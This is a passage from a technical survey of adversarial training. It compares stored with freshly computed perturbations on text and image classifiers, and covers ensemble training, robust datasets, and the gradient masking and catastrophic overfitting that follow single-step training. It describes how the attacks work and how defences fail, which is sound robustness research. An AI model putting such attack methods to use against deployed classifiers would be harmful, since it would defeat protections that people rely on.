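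The altered texts were mostly fair tests. In one study, 25 graduate students classified 98% of the original IMDB reviews correctly and 96% of the altered ones. On BoolQ, their accuracy fell from 89% to 83.5%, so some of the model's errors there may come from swaps that changed the correct answer.

### The size of the attack space

On SST-2, stored attacks did almost as well as fresh ones, at 84.6% against 85.3%. A plausible reason is that a nine-word sentence gives the attacker few options. With about 28 variants per sentence, an attack on a new model will often find the same text as the old attack, or a very similar one.

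The real number is probably even smaller. The published estimates match a calculation in which every replaceable word can change at once, without the limit of one changed word in ten. With that limit, only one word can be swapped in an average SST-2 sentence, which gives six or seven altered versions, while an IMDB review still has more than 10³⁰.

The BoolQ result only partly supports this explanation. Stored attacks achieved about 85% of the improvement from fresh attacks on SST-2, 66% on BoolQ and 35% on IMDB, which is the order expected from the size of the attack space. But BoolQ's 10²⁵ variants are already far too many for any training set to cover, so if the number of variants were the only factor, BoolQ's result should be much closer to IMDB's.

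The number of words that can change at once may be a better guide. It is one for a typical SST-2 sentence, ten for a BoolQ paragraph and 25 for an IMDB review. But other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. Ivgi and Berant used a larger language model for BoolQ, and SST-2 had less room for improvement because the undefended model's robust accuracy was only 11 points below its clean accuracy. Varying the number of permitted swaps on a single dataset would separate these explanations.

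### Image classifiers

An attacker has far more freedom to alter an image than a short sentence. Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, compared fixed and fresh perturbations on four sets of small greyscale images. Unlike a typical deep network, their model, Fuzzy ARTMAP, compares each image with a large collection of learned prototypes and predicts the label of the best match. During training, it sees each image once and either adjusts a prototype or adds a new one.

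Choosing the best match has no useful gradient, so Cairns and colleagues ran PGD on a smoothed version of the choice. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 of the pixel range, on test images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Fixed | Fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (digits) | 21.7% | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 61.5% | 14.8% | 51.2% |
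| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 24.4% | 14.9% | 34.0% |
| EMNIST-Letters (letters) | 37.1% | 13.0% | 26.9% |

Fixed perturbations did worse than no defence on every dataset, as they had on the census records, although this experiment used only one stored copy per image. Fresh perturbations did better than fixed ones on every dataset, but still worse than no defence on MNIST and EMNIST-Letters.

Training in a single pass may explain this disappointing result. Each perturbation is computed against the current model, but the model then trains on tens of thousands of other images and never returns to that one. By the end of training, most of the perturbations are out of date because they were computed against earlier versions of the model. An ordinary training loop attacks each image again on every pass through the data.

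Fresh perturbations lost their advantage when Cairns and colleagues trained only on perturbed images that the model got wrong. Fixed perturbations then scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than fresh ones on all four datasets. The best results came from combining that filter with fresh perturbations and starting with small budgets before moving to larger ones. Only this method beat no defence on every dataset, with 64.5% on MNIST and 39.8% on EMNIST-Letters. For this type of model, results depended on which training examples were used and in what order, as well as on how recently they were computed.

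Thakur, Ding and Li tested fixed perturbations with deep networks on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They attacked a trained network, added 50,000 altered images to the 50,000 originals and retrained. One attack, DeepFool, approximates the network as linear and looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The retrained network classified 90.13% of stored DeepFool test images correctly, but when they ran DeepFool again on the retrained network, it succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as before retraining. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which also searches for a small change, gave nearly the same result, with 90.8% accuracy on stored images and 99% success when rerun.

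The 99% figures overstate the failure somewhat. Both attacks look for the smallest change that works instead of staying within a fixed size limit, so they can defeat almost any network, including a fairly robust one. A better comparison would measure whether the attacks needed larger changes after retraining. There was also no network trained on fresh perturbations to compare with.

Fixed perturbations did help against universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 13%, and even 9,000 stored images brought it down to 26%. As with short sentences, the attacker can't adapt much, because one new pattern has to work on thousands of images, whereas an attacker who could perturb each image differently would not have this restriction. Thakur and colleagues concluded that the universal attack was not very strong.

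Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, using a network that looks for cancer in images of breast tissue. After retraining on stored adversarial examples, the network resisted 90% of the known ones, and its clean accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%. They report that new adversarial examples were still easy to find, but give no success rate, and they describe the process as a never-ending cycle of attack and retraining. They retrained only the final layers and left the layers that extract features unchanged, which may have made new attacks easier.

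### Testing a defence on stored attacks

The 90% figures for CIFAR-10 and for breast tissue show how a developer can mistake a failed defence for a good one. The usual procedure is to attack the original model on a set of test images, retrain, and then run the new model on those same altered images. This tests the new model only against a transferred attack, and the model has just trained on thousands of other images altered by attacking the original model. The test can still look proper because the new model has never seen the test images.

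Stored adversarial examples can still reveal a bad defence, because any that the model gets wrong is a successful attack. But a correct answer rules out only that one perturbation, so to estimate robust accuracy the developer has to rerun the attack on the final weights, and again after every later change to the model.

Using stored attacks can even reverse the ranking of defences. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues also tested a detector that watches for the long series of nearly identical images that an attacker submits while searching for an adversarial example. It stopped none of the known examples, since those need no search, but it noticed 99.5% of attempts to create new ones. Retraining came first on known examples and last on new ones. (The detector would not help against an attacker with a private copy of the model, who could search without submitting anything.)

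The same reversal occurs with perturbations from an unrelated model. When Cairns and colleagues attacked their USPS models with images computed on a separate convolutional network, the models trained on fixed perturbations scored highest, at 63.8%, compared with 57.3% for those trained on fresh ones and 48.4% for undefended models. Under white-box attack, the models trained on fixed perturbations came last. Fixed perturbations also came first under transferred attacks on Fashion-MNIST, but not on MNIST, where undefended models scored 92.1% and those trained on fixed perturbations 89.2%. Transferred attacks therefore don't always make a bad defence look better than it is, but nobody can tell from the transferred score alone whether they have.

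Public test sets have a related weakness. ImageNet-C is a fixed collection of photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, and researchers use it to rank methods for making classifiers more reliable. In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead used an image generator to alter photographs to mislead each classifier, and kept only the changes that still let a group of other models recognise the object. Training a standard network on noise chosen to mislead it had raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 50.4%, but on the images made for each classifier, the network scored 30.6% both with and without this training.

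The same method scored highest on both the fixed test set, ImageNet-C (68.0%), and the new images (52.6%). Zhang and colleagues also found that training on a stored set of generated images improved results in their own test. The changes in these images affect colour, texture and shape, and they transfer reasonably well between models, so they may stay useful for longer than perturbations that depend closely on one network's weights.

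## Perturbations from other models and datasets built to be robust

In most of these comparisons, the developer attacked one undefended model and stored the results. Better ways to prepare attacks in advance are to attack several different models, including some that are already robust, or to build a training set on which ordinary training produces a robust model.

### Attacks that the model cannot weaken

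*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) addresses a problem with using fast attacks to recompute perturbations against the current model. The perturbation δ(θ) depends on the weights θ that training is changing, so the training loss L(θ, x + δ(θ), y) can fall in two ways. The model can get better at resisting strong perturbations, or its weights can change so that the attack finds only weak ones. One-step attacks such as FGSM are prone to the second outcome because they rely on a single gradient.

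If the developer instead attacks a frozen model with weights θ₀, the loss is L(θ, x + δ(θ₀), y). Updating θ cannot change δ(θ₀), so the loss falls only if the model gets better at classifying those images. But as with other stored perturbations, a low loss on δ(θ₀) does not rule out a high loss on other perturbations within the budget.

Ensemble adversarial training therefore mixes the two kinds of attack. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues chose at random between the current model and a few frozen ones, attacked the chosen model with a single step, and replaced half of the batch with the perturbed images. With two frozen models, only a third of the batches need fresh perturbations, and the developer can compute the perturbations for the rest in advance. Slower convergence offsets part of this saving. An Inception v3 network needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 when all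 the attacks targeted the current model.

Tramèr and colleagues also derived a bound on the model's error under a future transferred attack. This error exceeds the training error by at most a discrepancy term, plus terms that shrink with more training data. The discrepancy is large if two classifiers can agree on images from the old attacks but disagree on images from the new one. Nobody can measure the discrepancy for an attack that doesn't exist yet, so the bound explains when the method should work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

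### Results on ImageNet

In the main experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception ResNet v2, a large image classifier, on ImageNet with a budget of 16/256. The frozen models were an Inception v3 and another Inception ResNet v2. To test the trained model, they computed five kinds of attack on each of three other networks and on all three combined, which gave 20 transferred attacks. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

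| Training | Clean images | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst of 20 transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Attacks on the current model only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Training only on attacks against the current model produced a network that looked robust to attacks computed against it but made many more errors under attacks transferred from other models. Adding attacks on the frozen models to training removed most of that gap and raised clean error by less than half a percentage point.

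The number of frozen models had little effect on error under transferred attacks. For Inception v3, using three instead of two lowered the worst such error only from 34.0% to 33.4%. Error under a one-step attack on the network itself rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, probably because fewer batches contained attacks on the current model. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit came from using attacks the model could not influence, and that the variety of sources added little.

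A two-step white-box attack still caused 58.3% errors on an Inception v3 trained only on one-step attacks against itself, and ensemble training did about as poorly against multi-step white-box attacks. The transferred multi-step attacks tested did less damage than one-step attacks, because they fitted their source model too closely to work well on another. The 27.0% figure therefore depended on attackers not finding a multi-step attack that transferred better.

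### The 2017 competition

Such attacks appeared within months, partly because of a competition that Google Brain organised at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on ImageNet-like photographs that had never been in a public dataset. The attack programs could not query the defences.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with 95.3% accuracy averaged over all the attacks, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network's weights, so other teams could compute white-box attacks on it and build it into their own defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the final results.

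| Defence | Rank among 107 entries | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser in front of four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the published network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random changes to the image, then the published network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The published network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The published network's average fell by 18 points between the two rounds, and one attack left it with almost no correct answers. Publishing the weights probably caused much of the fall, but the final round also used new photographs and stronger attacks, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of publication alone. According to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), all of the top four defences still included the network as a component.

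The winning defence was trained on fixed perturbations and beat every other entry on average. The team took 20,000 ImageNet photographs, used them to attack many models and combinations of models, and trained a separate network to remove the resulting perturbations before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports 14 types of attack in the training set, most of them multi-step attacks on several models at once. But at least one competitor's attack still reduced the winner's accuracy to 11.8%, so a defence's average accuracy over many submitted attacks is a poor guide to its accuracy against the strongest one.

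The same team also won both attack tracks with a multi-step attack that uses momentum. At each step, it adds the new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones. This steadies the attack's direction and makes it less likely to settle on a perturbation that works only on the source model. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), more than 40% of the perturbations fooled an ensemble-trained Inception v3, even though the attack computed them using only six other networks.

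In Tramèr and colleagues' own tests, their strongest ImageNet network kept 73% accuracy under the worst transferred attack. Three years later, they added a note to their paper, dated April 2020, reporting that the best transferred attack by then cut the network's accuracy to 22%. The note adds that other researchers had since made multi-step adversarial training work on ImageNet, and that it had become the leading defence against both transferred and white-box attacks.

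### Training against public models

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) returned to perturbations from other models, but aimed to defend only against an attacker who downloads a public model for the same task, attacks it, and hopes the result transfers to the target. This attacker cannot see the target's weights, train a new model or test many images on the target.

The PubDef defence uses PGD attacks on three or four public models trained in different ways. For CIFAR-10, one source model was trained normally, another was trained to resist noise, blur and similar damage, and two were adversarially trained. One of those two was trained against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel, and the other against perturbations with a limit on overall length. The developer computes all the attacks before training, then trains on clean images and a random selection of the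 stored attacks.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef by running 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models and reported its accuracy under the worst of the 264 combinations. They compared it with the best adversarially trained RobustBench model of the same design.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked | PubDef, clean | PubDef, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
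| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The undefended models scored 0% under attack on all three datasets. PubDef had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training and was much more robust to these attacks. Only three or four of the 264 attacks had appeared in training, and the unseen ones lowered accuracy by at most another 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Perturbations computed on different public models therefore seem to have a lot in common, and a few well-chosen source models can represent many. Training on all 24 source models raised robust accuracy by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

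The comparison favors PubDef because the other models were adversarially trained against a much stronger attacker. PubDef's accuracy drops to 0% under white-box PGD with enough steps.

PubDef also depends on other people's adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 28.5 points when Sitawarin and colleagues left out the source model trained against perturbations of limited length, and by 31.7 points when they left out the one trained on noise and blur.

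The savings in computation depend on how long training lasts. Preparing the attacks takes as long as 16 adversarial passes through the data, and each later pass takes about a fifth as long as an adversarial one. Training for fifty passes, including the preparation, therefore takes about as long as 26 adversarial passes. With fewer than 20 passes, the method saves nothing unless the developer reuses the stored attacks for several models.

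### Copying a robust model's features into a dataset

A more ambitious idea is to build robustness into the training images themselves, so that anyone could train a robust model in the ordinary way. Ilyas and colleagues did this in 2019 as part of their work on non-robust features, the patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. They started from an adversarially trained network and made a new image x_r for every training image x by solving

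min over x_r of ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

Here g(x) is the list of values in the network's last layer before the class scores. The search for x_r starts from an unrelated training image and changes it until g(x_r) matches g(x). The new image gets the label of x. Patterns that the robust network uses should then predict this label, while patterns it does not use still come mostly from the unrelated image and so do not predict it.

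They trained an ordinary network on these images and tested it on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, limiting the overall length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by little more than one brightness level.

| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | PGD, length 0.25 | PGD, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
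| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial (the source network) | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The new network gained only part of the source network's robustness and had lower clean accuracy. When Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset the same way from an ordinary network, training on it gave 0.82% robust accuracy against perturbations of length 0.25. The robustness therefore came from the adversarially trained source, which had itself required fresh perturbations throughout its training.

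They checked the result with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with another gradient-based attack, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. These tests would reveal an attack that had stopped too early, but because they rely on gradients, they could miss a network whose gradients had become useless for finding adversarial examples.

### What AutoAttack found

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tried to optimise the training images directly. To do this, they needed to know how a change to the images would alter the trained model, without retraining a network after every change. They used kernel regression, which has a formula for the trained model's predictions:

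f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ Y

K lists the similarity between every pair of training images, k(x) lists the similarity between x and each training image, and Y holds the labels. With a suitable measure of similarity, this formula describes an infinitely wide neural network at the end of training.

Their algorithm repeats two steps. It runs PGD on a batch of real images, using the model that the current training set would produce. It then adjusts the training images and labels to lower the loss on the attacked batch. The final dataset is fixed, but making it requires new attacks in every round.

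Ordinary networks trained on the finished dataset did remarkably well under PGD. Tsilivis and colleagues then ran AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, and also tested a new dataset built with the method of Ilyas and colleagues. These are the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
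| Adversarial | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |
| Ordinary, on the kernel-based dataset | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, on a dataset made as in 2019 | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |

Three other network designs also averaged below 1% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained on either dataset. On MNIST, networks trained on the kernel-based data had about 97% accuracy under PGD but zero under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained network had 88.77% under AutoAttack.

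The cause was gradient masking. Both datasets produced networks that were extremely confident about nearly every test image, so PGD had no useful gradients however many steps it took. Researchers had usually seen this problem in defences that added random or non-differentiable parts to a model, but here the training data alone caused it. The PGD score of 67.03% was suspicious on its own because it was more than twice that of the same network after adversarial training.

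Tsilivis and colleagues say their result shatters a long-standing claim, but they limit that result to perturbations that are large enough. A budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation about seven times as long as the 0.25 that Ilyas and colleagues used for their main result. The 2019 dataset could therefore protect against very small perturbations even if it gives no protection at the standard budget.

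### Robust data under smaller budgets

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, provide evidence that some robustness does survive AutoAttack at smaller budgets. Their method optimises the training images with a real network instead of a kernel formula. For each batch, it

1. updates the network once on the current version of the robust images,
2. attacks the original images with PGD, using the updated network, and
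3. changes the robust images slightly, in the direction that would have made the updated network better at classifying the attacked ones.

The labels stay the same. Ideally, the network would train to completion on the robust images before each change to them, but that would take far too much computation and memory, so the method approximates full training with a single update.

Wu and colleagues also analysed the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. They prove that an optimal robust dataset can keep the strong feature and set every weak feature to a constant. A linear classifier trained normally on this dataset gives the weak features no weight, as the robust optimum did in the linear example. Nobody can simply pick out and erase the weak features in photographs, so the algorithm has to find suitable changes by trial.

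For the experiments, they took an ordinary ResNet-18 and trained it further on each dataset. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Data for the further training | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 6.28% | 0.02% |
| Stored attacks on an ordinary network | 48.21% | 17.86% |
| Stored attacks on a robust network | 10.51% | 0.21% |
| Dataset of Ilyas and colleagues | 36.36% | 14.56% |
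| Dataset of Wu and colleagues | 54.74% | 26.79% |

The 2019 dataset gives some real robustness here, though less than plain stored attacks on an ordinary network. Those stored attacks did surprisingly well. The network in this experiment kept 84.66% clean accuracy at the smaller budget, whereas clean accuracy had fallen far when Fowl and colleagues trained only on stored PGD images. It may have helped that the network had already learned from ordinary photographs and that the perturbations were small. The linear example also had a threshold below which stored perturbations worked.

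Stored attacks computed against a robust network were almost useless for training a new network to be robust. Such attacks probably do not change the faint patterns that a robust network ignores, so the new network can still rely on those patterns.

The optimised dataset gained 6.5 points over stored attacks on an ordinary network at 2/255 and 9 at 4/255. Wu and colleagues did not test it at 8/255, and they chose not to compare it with adversarial training because their method produces a dataset, not a classifier. In a rough comparison, their dataset gave 27.35% accuracy against perturbations of length 0.5, while the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues scored 70.90%. The attacks and probably the networks differed, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

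The practical advantage is speed. On one graphics processor, making the dataset took about two hours and training a classifier on it took at most ten minutes, compared with more than a day for adversarial training. A developer who needs many small models might accept weaker protection in exchange for this speed. But making the dataset includes running a PGD attack on the changing network for every batch, so that stage still needs fresh perturbations.

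### When fixed data can be enough

Fixed data can protect a model if something prevents attackers from finding perturbations very different from the stored ones. PubDef relies on keeping the model's weights secret, so it doesn't suit a model that runs on users' own devices, where an attacker can extract them. Secrecy may not be enough if attackers can submit many images. Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs, cut PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8% with 1,000 queries per image, while the adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. A separate defence that adds random noise raised both models' accuracy under this attack to about 79%, but lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%.

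These defences also depend on attackers' methods staying much the same. Ensemble adversarial training lost most of its protection against transferred attacks within three years, although the network had not changed. PubDef resisted 260 attacks that it had not trained on, but all of them started from public models. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker might get past PubDef by training a private model.

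Fixed data can be useful even against an attacker who knows the weights if the attack space is small. Stored attacks worked almost as well as fresh ones on nine-word film reviews, where the attacker could usually change only one word. For photographs, a small attack space means a very small perturbation budget. Models trained on Wu and colleagues' best dataset lost about half of their robust accuracy when the budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the datasets that Tsilivis and colleagues tested gave essentially no protection.

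## When fresh attacks are too weak: single-step training

A developer who recomputes the attack at every update still has to decide how thoroughly to search for harmful perturbations. The fastest option is a single-step attack such as FGSM, which needs only two gradient passes per update. Although the perturbations are always fresh, networks trained this way can be very accurate under the single-step attack but have close to zero accuracy under an attack with more steps.

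### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, replacing half of each batch with images perturbed by a one-step attack on the current weights. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, accuracy rose from 76.6% on clean images to 87.0% on images perturbed by up to 16 brightness levels, so the attack had made the images easier to classify.

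They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change itself. The stored shift in the linear example revealed the label in a similar way, but here the perturbations are fresh. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't use that label.

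The effect disappeared with a one-step attack towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. A network trained and tested with that attack scored 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on attacked ones. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 leaked labels too, but only for 79 of 10,000 test images, which is why nobody had noticed.

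Preventing label leaking did not make the network robust to multi-step attacks. In a longer comparison with the least-likely-class attack, again at 16 levels, adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, but under a multi-step version of the same attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

Mądry and colleagues got a similar result when they trained networks on FGSM images with large perturbations. The networks fitted those images but did poorly on ordinary ones and had no robustness to PGD. The researchers attributed this to label leaking, but that can't be the full explanation, since the ImageNet network also failed when its training attack didn't use the true label.

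### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble training, which adds attacks on frozen models, because a network can lower its training loss by weakening the attack instead of resisting it. They point out that, if a sufficiently flexible network trains only on one-step attacks against itself, both routes can lead to a global minimum. At the one they call degenerate, the loss surface curves so sharply near each image that the FGSM perturbation, δ_FGSM(θ), falls far short of the worst case:

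L(θ, x + δ_FGSM(θ), y) ≪ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose the budget is eight brightness levels, and the loss along the line from an image to its FGSM version starts at 0.1, climbs to 2 after four levels and falls back to 0.1 after eight. FGSM computes the upward slope at the start, takes the full step and lands where the loss is 0.1. PGD with steps of one level would stop near the peak. FGSM training updates the weights using only the loss at the far end, so it does nothing to lower the peak.

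This is gradient masking that the training itself produces. Tramèr and colleagues looked for it in the Inception v3 network from the 2016 experiments. The one-step attack produced 19% as much loss as a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% as much on the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients had become a poor guide to where the loss was high, although they had not vanished. Their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

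To escape the sharp curvature near the image, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack that first moves every pixel up or down at random by half the budget. It then computes one gradient at the new point and uses the other half of the budget for a step along the gradient's sign. The table gives error rates on ImageNet with a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks |
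|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

On the ordinary network, taking two gradient steps did the most damage. On the adversarially trained network, the attack was stronger when its first step was random instead of following the gradient at the original image.

The one-step perturbations had also become weaker against other networks. Perturbations computed on the ordinary Inception v3 produced a 39.2% error rate on an Inception v4, while those computed on the adversarially trained version produced 31.1%. If the network had only learned to resist strong perturbations, the ones computed on it should still have worked about as well on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers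 did not intend. Their ensemble training reduced the masking but did not remove it.

Training on the randomised attack was not enough either. An MNIST network trained this way classified over 90% of images correctly under the same attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

### Random starts that work, up to a point

One-step training had a poor reputation until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, found a version that produced models able to withstand PGD. They start from a point chosen uniformly at random within the whole budget, take one FGSM step and clip the result back to the budget. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. All runs used the same training speedups, including low-precision arithmetic.

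| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues describe their method as just as effective as PGD training. It matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but PGD training with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points better. The evidence for this claim is stronger on MNIST. For small networks and a budget of 0.1, Wong and colleagues used an exact method to prove robustness, and got 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking cannot inflate those figures, because the proof does not depend on an attack.

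The two results of 0.00% come from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks. This loss can't be detected from clean accuracy, and a network that scored 0.00% has the highest clean accuracy in the table.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. Training went well for about the first 22 passes through the data. Then, within about one pass, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

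### What happens to the loss surface

To measure how close the loss comes to being linear within the budget, as FGSM assumes, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget around it:

gradient alignment = E [ cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The value is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the one-step attack was nearly as good as the longer one.

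Networks tend to start with high alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment is at least 0.5 for a wide network with one convolutional layer and random initial weights, and they measured about 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. FGSM therefore stops working only after the weights change in some particular way.

A network with only four filters also collapsed, and they traced this to one filter that had become a kind of edge detector known to amplify noise. Tiny changes to the pixels then switched many of the network's ReLU units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

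Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show the distorted surface more clearly in *SORA*. They attacked a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255, using FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy fell sharply with steps of two brightness levels but was high again with steps of six, much like the peak in the example above. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network does well only at certain perturbation sizes. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed in 2016 that training with one fixed budget made networks robust only to that budget, so they drew a random budget for each image instead.

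### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network rarely trains on smaller shifts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD and then enlarging every pixel's shift to ε before training on the image. The network's accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training. Variety was therefore unnecessary, at least when the search for perturbations was good.

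Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a step of size α, followed by clipping, the average squared change to a pixel is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With Wong and colleagues' preferred step of 1.25ε, the square root of this is about 0.89ε, or roughly seven brightness levels instead of eight. Plain FGSM with a seven-level step and no randomness scored 45.35%, about the same as the random start's 45.60%, when both runs stopped before any collapse. With a step of 2ε, the size at which random-start training collapsed, the formula gives the full length ε.

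Shortening the perturbation only moves the problem to larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255.

### Gradient alignment and larger noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, which adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as alignment falls. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, four times the usual budget. Because the penalty depends on gradients, the weight update has to differentiate through a gradient, and training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

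de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoid that cost by using more noise. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a full FGSM step from there and does not clip the result. Clipping, they found, cancels part of the FGSM step and leaves a perturbation closer to plain noise. At 10/255, where random-start training had failed, N-FGSM reached 41.56% under 50-step PGD. Across a range of budgets it matched or beat GradAlign.

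N-FGSM casts doubt on the idea that shorter perturbations prevent collapse, because its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as plain FGSM's if the noise is unrelated to the sign of the gradient. de Jorge and colleagues suggest that heavy noise during training keeps the loss surface smooth. In their tests at ε = 8/255, noise of up to ε with a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε with the same noise gave zero. Training with longer steps and no noise also collapsed. Both explanations may be partly right, since a shorter step reduces the error on a given surface, while noise may change the surface.

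Chance also seems to affect the outcome. With a budget of 6/255 on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw random-start training collapse after three passes through the data, while plain FGSM training did not. De Jorge and colleagues saw the opposite, with robust accuracy of 0.08% for plain FGSM, 16.49% for the random start and 17.12% for N-FGSM. On MNIST, where repeated runs take less compute, Wong and colleagues trained ten networks on the randomised attack of Tramèr and colleagues. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the same procedure evidently produces a fairly robust network on some runs and a defenceless one on others.

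### Adapting the step size

SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adjusts the length of the step during training. It uses two gradients that one-step training computes anyway. The attack needs the input gradient g at its starting point, and the weight update can supply the input gradient g′ at the attacked image for almost no extra work. From these, SORA computes

v = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

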